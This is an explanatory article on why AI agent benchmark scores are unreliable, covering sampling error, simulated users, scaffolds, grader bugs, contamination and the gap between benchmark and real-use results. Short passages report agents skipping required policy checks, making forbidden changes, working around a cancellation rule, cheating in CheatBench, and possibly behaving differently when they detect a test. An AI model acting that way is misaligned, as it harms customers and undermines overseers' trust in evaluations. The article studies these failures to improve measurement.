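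Some agents' scores barely change between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a computer-use agent got full credit in all five runs on 42 of 50 tasks and never got it on six others. Its pass@1 was 87.2%, its pass@5 was 88.0%, and the counts imply a pass^5 of 84%. By contrast, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a long office task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the harness reset the software to the same state before every run.

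### How large is the error from chance?

If an agent attempts N tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is roughly how far the score would typically be from the agent's average over many similar sets of tasks. A score of 60% on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 46% to 74%. GPT-5's 58.0% in Inspect Evals has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the leaderboard's 62.5% is well inside its 95% interval.

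Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what repeated trials do to this error. With n trials of each task,

(standard error)² = (V_between + V_within/n) / N.

V_between measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another, and V_within measures how much results vary between trials of the same task. Repeating each task reduces only V_within's contribution to the standard error. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. For 50 such tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points with one trial per task and 5.0 with four, and it stays above 4.0 however many trials are run per task.

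Repetition may help even less in practice. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Variation between runs of the same task made up 34% of the total variance, so unlimited repetition would have cut the standard error by about a fifth.

V_between, the variance between tasks, matters only for claims that go beyond the benchmark. Running these 50 tasks many times can show precisely how an agent does on them, but learning how it does on airline requests in general requires more tasks. Repetition also can't correct false passes or false fails. A common mistake is to treat four trials of 50 tasks as 200 independent results. The resulting standard error of 3.5 points is too small, because trials of the same task tend to turn out alike.

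Comparisons are more precise if both agents attempt the same tasks, since the same tasks are usually hard for both. If two agents each have a standard error of 7 points and their task scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, compared with 10 if one ignores the pairing. One agent would still have to lead by about 14 points for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists 26 entries on its *TAU-bench Airline* page, each based on one run of 50 tasks. The top eight range from 48% to 56%, a difference of four tasks, so their order is very weak evidence of which agent is better.

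### A different simulated customer

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from τ²-bench and used seven different models as the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The range was wider in two of the four domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% |
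| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% |

Each customer had only one trial per task, but a gap of 30 points on 114 retail tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Much of the spread in the average comes from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Without it, the average would range from 72.0% to 79.6%, half the original spread.

The agent's pass rate was about 50 percentage points lower when the simulated customer abandoned the goal, stopped early or accepted the wrong outcome. More often, the customer gave information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the pass rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful trials. The same score can therefore come from different tests. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 94.7% with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer. According to a model judge, Sonnet followed all its instructions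 in 47% of the conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a smaller effect on τ-bench's retail tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, scores were similar whether GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Kimi K2 Thinking simulated the customer, but replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 changed the score by nearly 9 points.

Scores on other benchmarks depend less on the simulated customer. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation across customer models was 2.2 points, and in *BizAgentBench* (2026) the agent's score stayed between 30.7% and 36.0% with four different customers. Clear instructions to the customer may be part of the reason. The first version of *BizAgentBench*'s customer prompt led to rule violations on 4 of 50 tasks, and a revised version that spelled out the order of the customer's actions led to none.

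### A different scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and tool calls, another made a full plan and then carried it out, and the third divided planning, acting and rating among several agents. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on medium-difficulty questions varied by up to 28 points depending on the scaffold. Among the three Anthropic models, Opus, the strongest, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

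Coding scores also change with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Small details of a scaffold can decide a trial. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict scaffold rejects the call, while a lenient one repairs it. When a conversation becomes too long, some scaffolds drop the oldest messages and others summarise them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare models under one fixed scaffold (*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, 2026). This would give every model the same conditions, but Starace's results suggest that the choice of scaffold would favour some models.

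*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this matters for rankings, using data from HAL and another collection of benchmarks. Its reliability coefficient is the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents (a model with its scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which agent to use even if it doesn't reliably show which model is better.

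More tasks don't solve this problem. With unlimited tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is at most

V_model / (V_model + V_match/s),

where V_model measures lasting differences between models and V_match measures how much better some models do with particular scaffolds. If V_match is half of V_model, the limit is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.80 with two. In the HAL data, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. These are rough estimates, because HAL used only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark.

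Some score differences between scaffolds are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench varied by up to 26.7 points across four scaffolds. That is a difference of only four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise in a single trial at two tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), by Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han, compared switching a coding agent's scaffold with rerunning the agent on the same one. No scaffold was best for every model, and switching changed the result on about as many tasks as rerunning did.

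### Memory and time limits

Terminal-Bench specifies how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource settings, as Gian Segato describes in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Under the strictest setting, which stopped any container that exceeded the specified amount even briefly, 5.8% of the tasks ended in an infrastructure error. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

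Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. When the limit rose to three times the specified resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was then removed, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Without a limit, the agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing several large Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

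A tight resource limit favours agents that use few resources, and a generous one favours agents that make good use of extra resources. Either is reasonable to test, but the scores are not comparable. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Segato has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because the servers that run the models are busier at some hours, but Anthropic hasn't measured this. Segato advises being sceptical of any lead below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

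Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Leading models rarely reach that limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

### The half that nobody graded

The causes above all change what happens during a trial. The software that runs the grader can also fail afterwards, and this can't be seen from the score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found several such failures in HAL and τ²-bench by recalculating published results from their records, without running any agent.

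*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports that its shared harness eliminates common implementation bugs. The paper tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds, a general-purpose one called Generalist and a benchmark-specific one called Tool-Calling. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. The general-purpose design appeared to reduce scores substantially.

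τ-bench grades a trial only after the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent one last message and quit before the customer could reply. In those trials the grader never ran, and HAL recorded a score of zero. Only 51% of Generalist's trials reached the grader, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's.

Liu replayed the agent's actions from the ungraded trials and applied the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap disappeared. Generalist had trailed for eight of the nine models and still trailed for seven, mostly by a few points.

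The corrected score looks slightly better than it is, because most of the gain came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an agent can pass without helping the customer. On tasks that require a change, the score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That smaller rise is harder to dispute, because the agent had made the required change itself in all 23 of the newly passed trials. The full correction is still the fair one for comparing scaffolds, since Tool-Calling had benefited from the same lenient rule all along. The correction also affects Hardy and colleagues' results, because they used HAL's airline data. Some of the apparent scaffold effect there is probably due to missing grades.

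Liu found two more errors at HAL. The cost column counted some model calls twice, so 70 of 134 runs were listed at exactly double their correct cost. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 appears at $149.98 but cost $74.99. The other error was in the records of what the agents did. When τ-bench's grader ran the reference actions, the software added them to the agent's own actions. This happened in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed a complete correct solution. A model trained on these records would be trained partly on the benchmark's reference solutions.

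### New grading code, old trials

The developers of τ²-bench let people regrade saved trials with newer code, so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu tested this on three domains:

| Domain | What had changed | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code, with a public warning | One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | Different criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, with no warning about comparisons | Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places |
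| Telecom | A fault in how the code recognised certain files | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking correction was legitimate, and the developers published the scores before and after it. The telecom result was wrong. In some telecom trials there is no simulated customer, and the agent operates the customer's phone itself. The regrading code identified these trials by checking for one agent name, but four files had a slightly different name. For those files, the code rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, so every replayed action on the phone failed. The program printed warnings but still produced a score. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drop.

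Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and by then the site had notes about them. The airline page now describes Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. HAL has not corrected the scores, costs or records themselves. By 3 November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

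HAL confirmed its three errors, so they are about as certain as such findings get. Liu examined only two leaderboards but expects similar errors on others, because most have the same components. The audit also had to be corrected, because its first version missed 73 Generalist trials that the grader had scored. It missed them because the grader's actions were in the middle of the record instead of at the end.

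### More than an average

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat some of this variation as a property worth measuring. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated trials have similar results, steps and costs? | Five trials of each task |
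| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Tool failures, new data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it has succeeded? | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | A model judge reads the transcript |

The consistency of results is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of trials that succeeded. With five trials, a task scores 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so the metric is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

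Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. Reliability, averaged over the first three dimensions, improved much less than accuracy, and barely improved on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and new data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

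Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, it was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, which is what matters when deciding which answers to check. Faulty answer keys also distort measurements of confidence. Agents looked more overconfident on τ-bench's full set of airline tasks than on the 26 sound ones, because an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

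The study used one scaffold for each benchmark and set the temperature to zero where possible, so other setups might give different results. The safety figures also depend on a model judge, which is one reason to trust them less than the other figures.

### What to report with a score

Readers often can't tell which of these causes explains a difference in scores, because papers leave out the details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored twelve papers on how fully they described the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified its environment by a hash of the contents. Several used only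 a label, which can later point to different software.

One person did the scoring, and some decisions were close. The audit covered the papers that introduced each benchmark, and later reports of scores may contain more detail. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers score lower partly because they have to describe a scaffold, which the older benchmarks don't have. Their own figures don't support this, because the agent papers would average 0.36 without the scaffold category.

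The table shows what a complete report could look like for an invented agent that attempts 50 tasks four times each:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score and trials | 60%, from 120 successes in 200 trials |
| 95% interval | 49% to 71%, calculated from the 50 task averages |
| Consistency | pass^4 = 36%, or 18 tasks solved in all four trials |
| Graded fraction | 200 of 200 trials reached the grader |
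| Versions | Model and date of the run, benchmark, grading code, hash of the environment |
| Scaffold | Name and version, prompts, tools, maximum number of steps |
| Simulated user | Model and prompt |
| Resources | Guaranteed memory, memory at which the system stops the trial, time limit |

Reporting the graded fraction takes a few lines of code, and "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have exposed the problem with Generalist. Benchmark operators should also count tasks they never ran. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The other 23 could change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

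Version numbers are more useful if they also show what to do with old results. Terminal-Bench now increases the first number when a change to the tasks or resources requires rerunning the agents, and the second when regrading saved trials is enough. If only the third number changes, the old scores still count.

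## What does a benchmark score show about an agent in use?

VentureBeat claimed in a headline that leading AI models fail one in three "production attempts". The article itself gives that figure, from Stanford University's AI Index report, as the failure rate on structured benchmarks. Production means real use, so the headline presented a benchmark score as the rate at which agents fail in use.

Using a benchmark score to predict how well an agent will work at a company requires several assumptions. The grader has to pass work the company would accept and fail the rest. The benchmark's tasks, test environment and simulated users have to resemble the company's work, live systems and customers. The agent also has to behave in use as it did in the test.

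Suppose a company's work consists of several types of request, and type i makes up a share w_i of them. If the agent succeeds at type i in a share q_i of cases, then

success in use = Σ w_i q_i.

A benchmark instead measures Σ v_i p_i, where v_i is the share of its tasks that belong to type i and p_i is the agent's pass rate on them. This can differ from the success rate in use if the benchmark has a different mix of tasks, or if its checks, environment or users make p_i differ from q_i, the agent's success rate on type i in use. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a score that matches the rate in use doesn't show that the task mix and pass rates also match.

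### The right result without the required check

An airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation and says they booked it that morning. The agent should look up the booking time, but it takes the customer's word and cancels. The customer was telling the truth, so the final database is correct and the grader passes the trial.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in τ²-bench's airline tasks. It uses an existing tool that turns a written policy into a guard for each action that changes the database. The guard for cancellations, for example, looks up the reservation and compares its time with the current time. For every change in a finished transcript, the detector runs the guard to find which information it needs, then checks whether any earlier tool call would have returned that information. If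 none would have and the final state is still correct, the trial counts as a near miss.

Six models attempted 50 tasks four times each:

| Model | Trials with a database change | Near misses, share of those trials | Near misses, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 7.0% |
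| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% | 6.1% |

The range of 8% to 17% is the share of trials that were near misses, although Im cites it as the share of state-changing calls that violated policy. In a near miss, the agent makes a change without finding out whether the policy protects what it is changing, but changes nothing that is protected. Near misses were a larger share of passed trials, at least for Qwen, which made changes in 144 trials but passed only about 78 of its 200. They therefore made up at least 15% of its passes that involved a change.

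One of the researchers labelled about 400 trials by hand to test the detector, and the version they adopted made no mistakes on them. But they chose that version because it did best on those labels, and it may do worse on the other four models. A version whose search code came from a different model was wrong in more than half of the cases it flagged.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the same idea to single calls and counts only passed trials. A plain agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. With PolicyGuide, a system that guides the agent through the whole procedure, the rates fell to 15.6% and 34.7%. With another safeguard, PolicyGuard, the airline rate was 32.5%, higher than the plain agent's.

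Some reports of violations that a benchmark missed are less convincing than they seem. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline trial in which an agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The paper says the policy does not permit this workaround and that τ²-bench gave full credit because a cancellation was the expected action. But if the reference solution had not included the upgrade, the cabin in the final database would have been wrong and the trial would have failed. The benchmark's designers almost certainly included the upgrade, which means they read the policy differently from *Soteria*.

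*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds that in seven of the 50 airline tasks, an unclear or conflicting policy rule leaves more than one defensible answer. τ³-bench, the next version of the benchmark, changed 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven. Two of the seven depend on the same clause, and τ³-bench now allows a workaround in one but not in the other. The simulated customer's instructions settle each case, but the clause itself is unchanged, so the next person to write a task that depends on it will face the same ambiguity.

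The number of violations also depends on which rules are counted. According to *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 τ²-bench trials where it got full marks. In most of the violations across all 140 of its trials, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the customer would probably never notice. A company that wants to know how often an agent skips an identity check is better off writing an assertion for that rule than relying on the total number of violations.

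### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

A patch becomes part of an open-source project only when a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, agrees to merge it. METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review agents' patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They judged 296 patches by five models on 95 tasks, and 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

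The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches. The project had already accepted all of them once, so the rejections show how much reviewers differ. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with mergeable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The models passed the tests on an average of 56% of the tasks, so the unadjusted gap means that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

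Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes turn down good patches but never accept bad ones. On that assumption, 0.37/0.68 = 54% of the passing patches were good enough. If maintainers also accepted one bad patch in ten, the share would be (0.37 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 47%. Either way, roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark would not have been good enough for the project.

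Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench has no tests for those faults, and many of them would be hard to judge with code.

The study gave agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the problems. The review was lenient in that maintainers ignored missing tests they would normally have asked for. They also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for today's models is unknown.

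It's also unclear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the adjusted merge rate rose faster than the test score.

### Work that code can check

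Designers choose tasks partly because code can check them, so their benchmarks leave out some kinds of work. For example, an airline can test whether an agent cancels the right booking, but would find it much harder to test whether the agent gives good advice on changing the cancellation policy.

METR has tried to cover both tasks with checkable answers and tasks that are hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on checkable tasks, public models now succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review,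 describes two of these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Training probably widens this difference. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easiest to compute where code can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. Models then improve most on the kind of work that benchmarks test. An average over checkable tasks would therefore overstate ability across a whole job, even if each check were perfect.

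A benchmark task also leaves out part of the work it is taken from. OpenAI points out that the problem reports and code changes behind SWE-bench come from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. A benchmark keeps the report, the code and the tests, but omits the conversation in which people worked out what they wanted, which an agent in use may have to hold itself.

The mix of tasks affects a benchmark's results even when every task is checkable. In the τ²-bench trials that Im ran without extra safeguards, agents made a forbidden change to the database in 19.3% of cases on airline tasks and 0.8% on retail tasks. The overall rate was 11.1% because the set had 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. If only one in ten of a company's requests resembled the airline tasks and the rest resembled the retail tasks, the same agents would make forbidden changes in 0.1 × 19.3 + 0.9 × 0.8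 = 2.7% of cases. A company can do this calculation for its own work if it knows its mix of requests and the benchmark publishes results by task type.

### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code. The reference answers for SWE-bench are fixes to popular software that were on the web before the benchmark existed. New benchmarks reach the web when designers publish tasks and answers for others to check, people copy them into other projects, and teams post transcripts of successful trials. The next model's training data may include all of this. Developers can search the data for exact copies and delete them, but translated or reworded copies are harder to find.

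If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the tasks and succeeds at the others with probability p, its expected score is

m + (1 − m)p.

With m = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the score is 0.60. The same model would succeed half the time on a company's own bookings and bugs, because they aren't in the training data. Memorization can distort comparisons even more, because m differs between models and readers rarely know it. The formula also leaves out partial memory: a model may remember only a detail, such as a parameter name that the tests require.

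Freezing an environment makes memorisation a bigger problem, because every trial has the same answer. Designers can keep some tasks private or write new ones after a model's training data ends. If a program generates the starting data, they can also change the names, numbers and dates and recompute the reference state. An agent that repeated a memorised sequence of tool calls would then fail, for example by cancelling the wrong booking.

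### Broken pages and moving targets

The websites in a frozen benchmark load every time. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026) added common website failures to three existing benchmarks, WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL. Its tool sits on the network between the agent and the site, and can simulate server errors, unstable connections and unexpected pop-ups without changing the benchmark's tasks. Agents' success rates fell significantly on all three benchmarks.

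Agents can learn to cope with such failures. Kara and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery from errors, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%, so the relative figure alone doesn't show whether the trained agent is dependable. In reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models handled tool failures well. The two results are compatible if a tool that returns a clear error message is easier to deal with than a half-loaded web page.

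*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) puts agents in a more hostile environment, a grid game where they must collect key fragments and leave through a door. The agent sees only a small area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Hazards spread, moves sometimes fail, and every 50 steps the agent may land somewhere else on the grid. After 100 steps, its actions become less reliable or use more energy. The agent can also use energy to look further or reveal hidden squares.

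Five models played 50 games on each size of grid. These are the shares they won:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with the size of the grid, so a weaker model can beat a stronger one, but chance could explain these changes. Gemini 3 Pro leads by one game on the smallest grid and trails Gemini 3 Flash by 14 points, or seven games out of 50, on the middle one. The low success rates are better established, but every game in the table had all the disturbances switched on, so the table can't show how much of the difficulty comes from them and how much from the puzzle. Separate experiments varied one disturbance at a time, but with only five games per setting.

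A live environment can also lack information that a benchmark supplies. τ²-bench gives the agent the airline's policy and tools for looking up most of the relevant facts. In a real organisation, the fact that makes an action forbidden may be in a system the agent can't access. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on requests that looked harmless to them but broke an organisational rule. Depending on the model, agents went ahead in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. They had no way to know the actions were forbidden, and a better score on a benchmark that puts every rule in the prompt wouldn't help. Either the agent needs access to the missing facts, or software with that access needs to check its actions.

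### Customers who are mistaken or lying

The near misses in the airline tasks were harmless because the simulated customers told the truth. Rabinovich and colleagues give another example, in which a patient books a clinic appointment and claims the discount for Gold members. Nearly all the agents they tried accepted the claim without checking the membership. All of them would pass a benchmark in which the patient was honest.

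Suppose an agent skips a necessary check in 12% of requests, and 2% of customers are wrong about the fact in question. If the two are unrelated, the agent makes an unjustified change in 24 of every 10,000 requests. That may be tolerable for seat changes, but for discounts the share of customers making false claims would rise above 2%, because people who find out that the agent skips the check have a reason to claim a discount they aren't entitled to. A designer can easily test for skipped checks by making the simulated customer mistaken or dishonest and changing the reference state to match.

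Simulated customers also talk differently from real ones. They have fixed instructions and, as Jain and Sandhu found, often volunteer information before the agent asks for it. Real customers may be undecided or change their minds, and the agent has to do more of the work when a customer has lost the booking number and remembers the wrong date.

Real users can also make an agent more successful by noticing mistakes, explaining what they meant and asking for another attempt, which the maintainers in METR's study could not do. A benchmark with one attempt and no feedback may therefore understate what a person can achieve with the agent while overstating what the agent can do alone.

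### The agent that goes to work

An agent may detect that it is being tested and act differently. Frozen environments contain many clues, such as REAL's invented brand names and EmailBench's tiny mailbox. A deterministic grader scores only what the agent did in the test, so it can't show whether the agent would have acted differently in real use.

Small changes in setting can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, whether or not it suspects a test. In *CheatBench*, for example, cheating depended heavily on how the task was worded. It is therefore risky to assume that good conduct in one environment will carry over to another, though this result doesn't show that a model had recognised a test. A more direct experiment would give an agent the same tasks with and without clues that it is being tested, and compare its success and rule violations.

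The agent a company uses often differs somewhat from the one tested, because the company may use another scaffold, connect its own tools or add safeguards. Im found no significant reduction in forbidden changes after adding models that reviewed each change in advance, so a score without safeguards doesn't necessarily understate how safe the agent is with them. Because a safeguard changes the agent, a company that adds one should run the test again.

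### Scores beside results from real use

Comparing an agent's benchmark scores with its success at work can test the whole chain at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A single benchmark score could not have predicted all three figures, even within one company.

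*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of tasks that agents complete at work with the length that benchmarks imply. It uses an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. Naam calculates a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the real-use figure for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the figure for Google, about 9 minutes.

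The ratios are probably too high. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores rather than taking it from METR's measurements. In November, METR's longest measurement for a public model was 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and the length at 80% must be shorter. When Naam matched the estimates to the particular models the companies used, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also notes that some tasks at work may be impossible for anyone. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, or count it as a success if the agent says they can't be done.

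The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks succeeds about half the time at roughly that length, which is perhaps a tenth of METR's 27-hour figure. The comparison is rough because the models and the work differ, but it suggests that agents fall furthest short of their scores where a company needs them to succeed nearly every time. This fits the evidence on skipped checks and unmerged code.

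An agent's success rate without help also doesn't measure how useful it is to the person using it. In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, yet METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Users have to write instructions, read the result and fix any mistakes. An agent that completes half of its tasks can still slow its user down if it takes long enough to identify the failures.

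Benchmark scores and results in production could be correlated over time even if the benchmark measured something irrelevant, because newer models score higher and companies get better at using models each year. A more informative study would compare several models on the same work in the same month to see whether those with higher scores did better.

### What a controlled test can establish

A test can be useful even if it doesn't resemble ordinary work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to make a model-training program run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task is much narrower than a real job, and the speed-up may be quite different for other work.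 But because everyone had the same task and the models were assigned at random, the design can separate the effect of the model from differences in the people or the work.

Deterministic benchmarks allow the same kind of comparison between agents, or between two versions of one agent. Even a faulty grader can be good enough. If it has the same false-pass rate a and false-fail rate b for both versions, then

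observed difference = true difference × (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 8.5 points. The errors shrink the difference but can't reverse it if a + b is below 1.

The assumption that both versions have the same error rates is strong. In METR's study of maintainers, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so a team comparing only test scores would have seen almost no difference between them. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The assumption is safer for two versions of the same agent that differ in one prompt or tool, because they are likely to make similar mistakes.

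A higher score is usually good evidence that an agent is better at the kind of task in the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much better. A gain from 60% to 70% may come from easy tasks that an earlier scaffold handled badly, while a gain from 80% to 90% may come from much harder ones. A ten-point gain could make no difference to a company, or it could include the one task the company wanted to automate.

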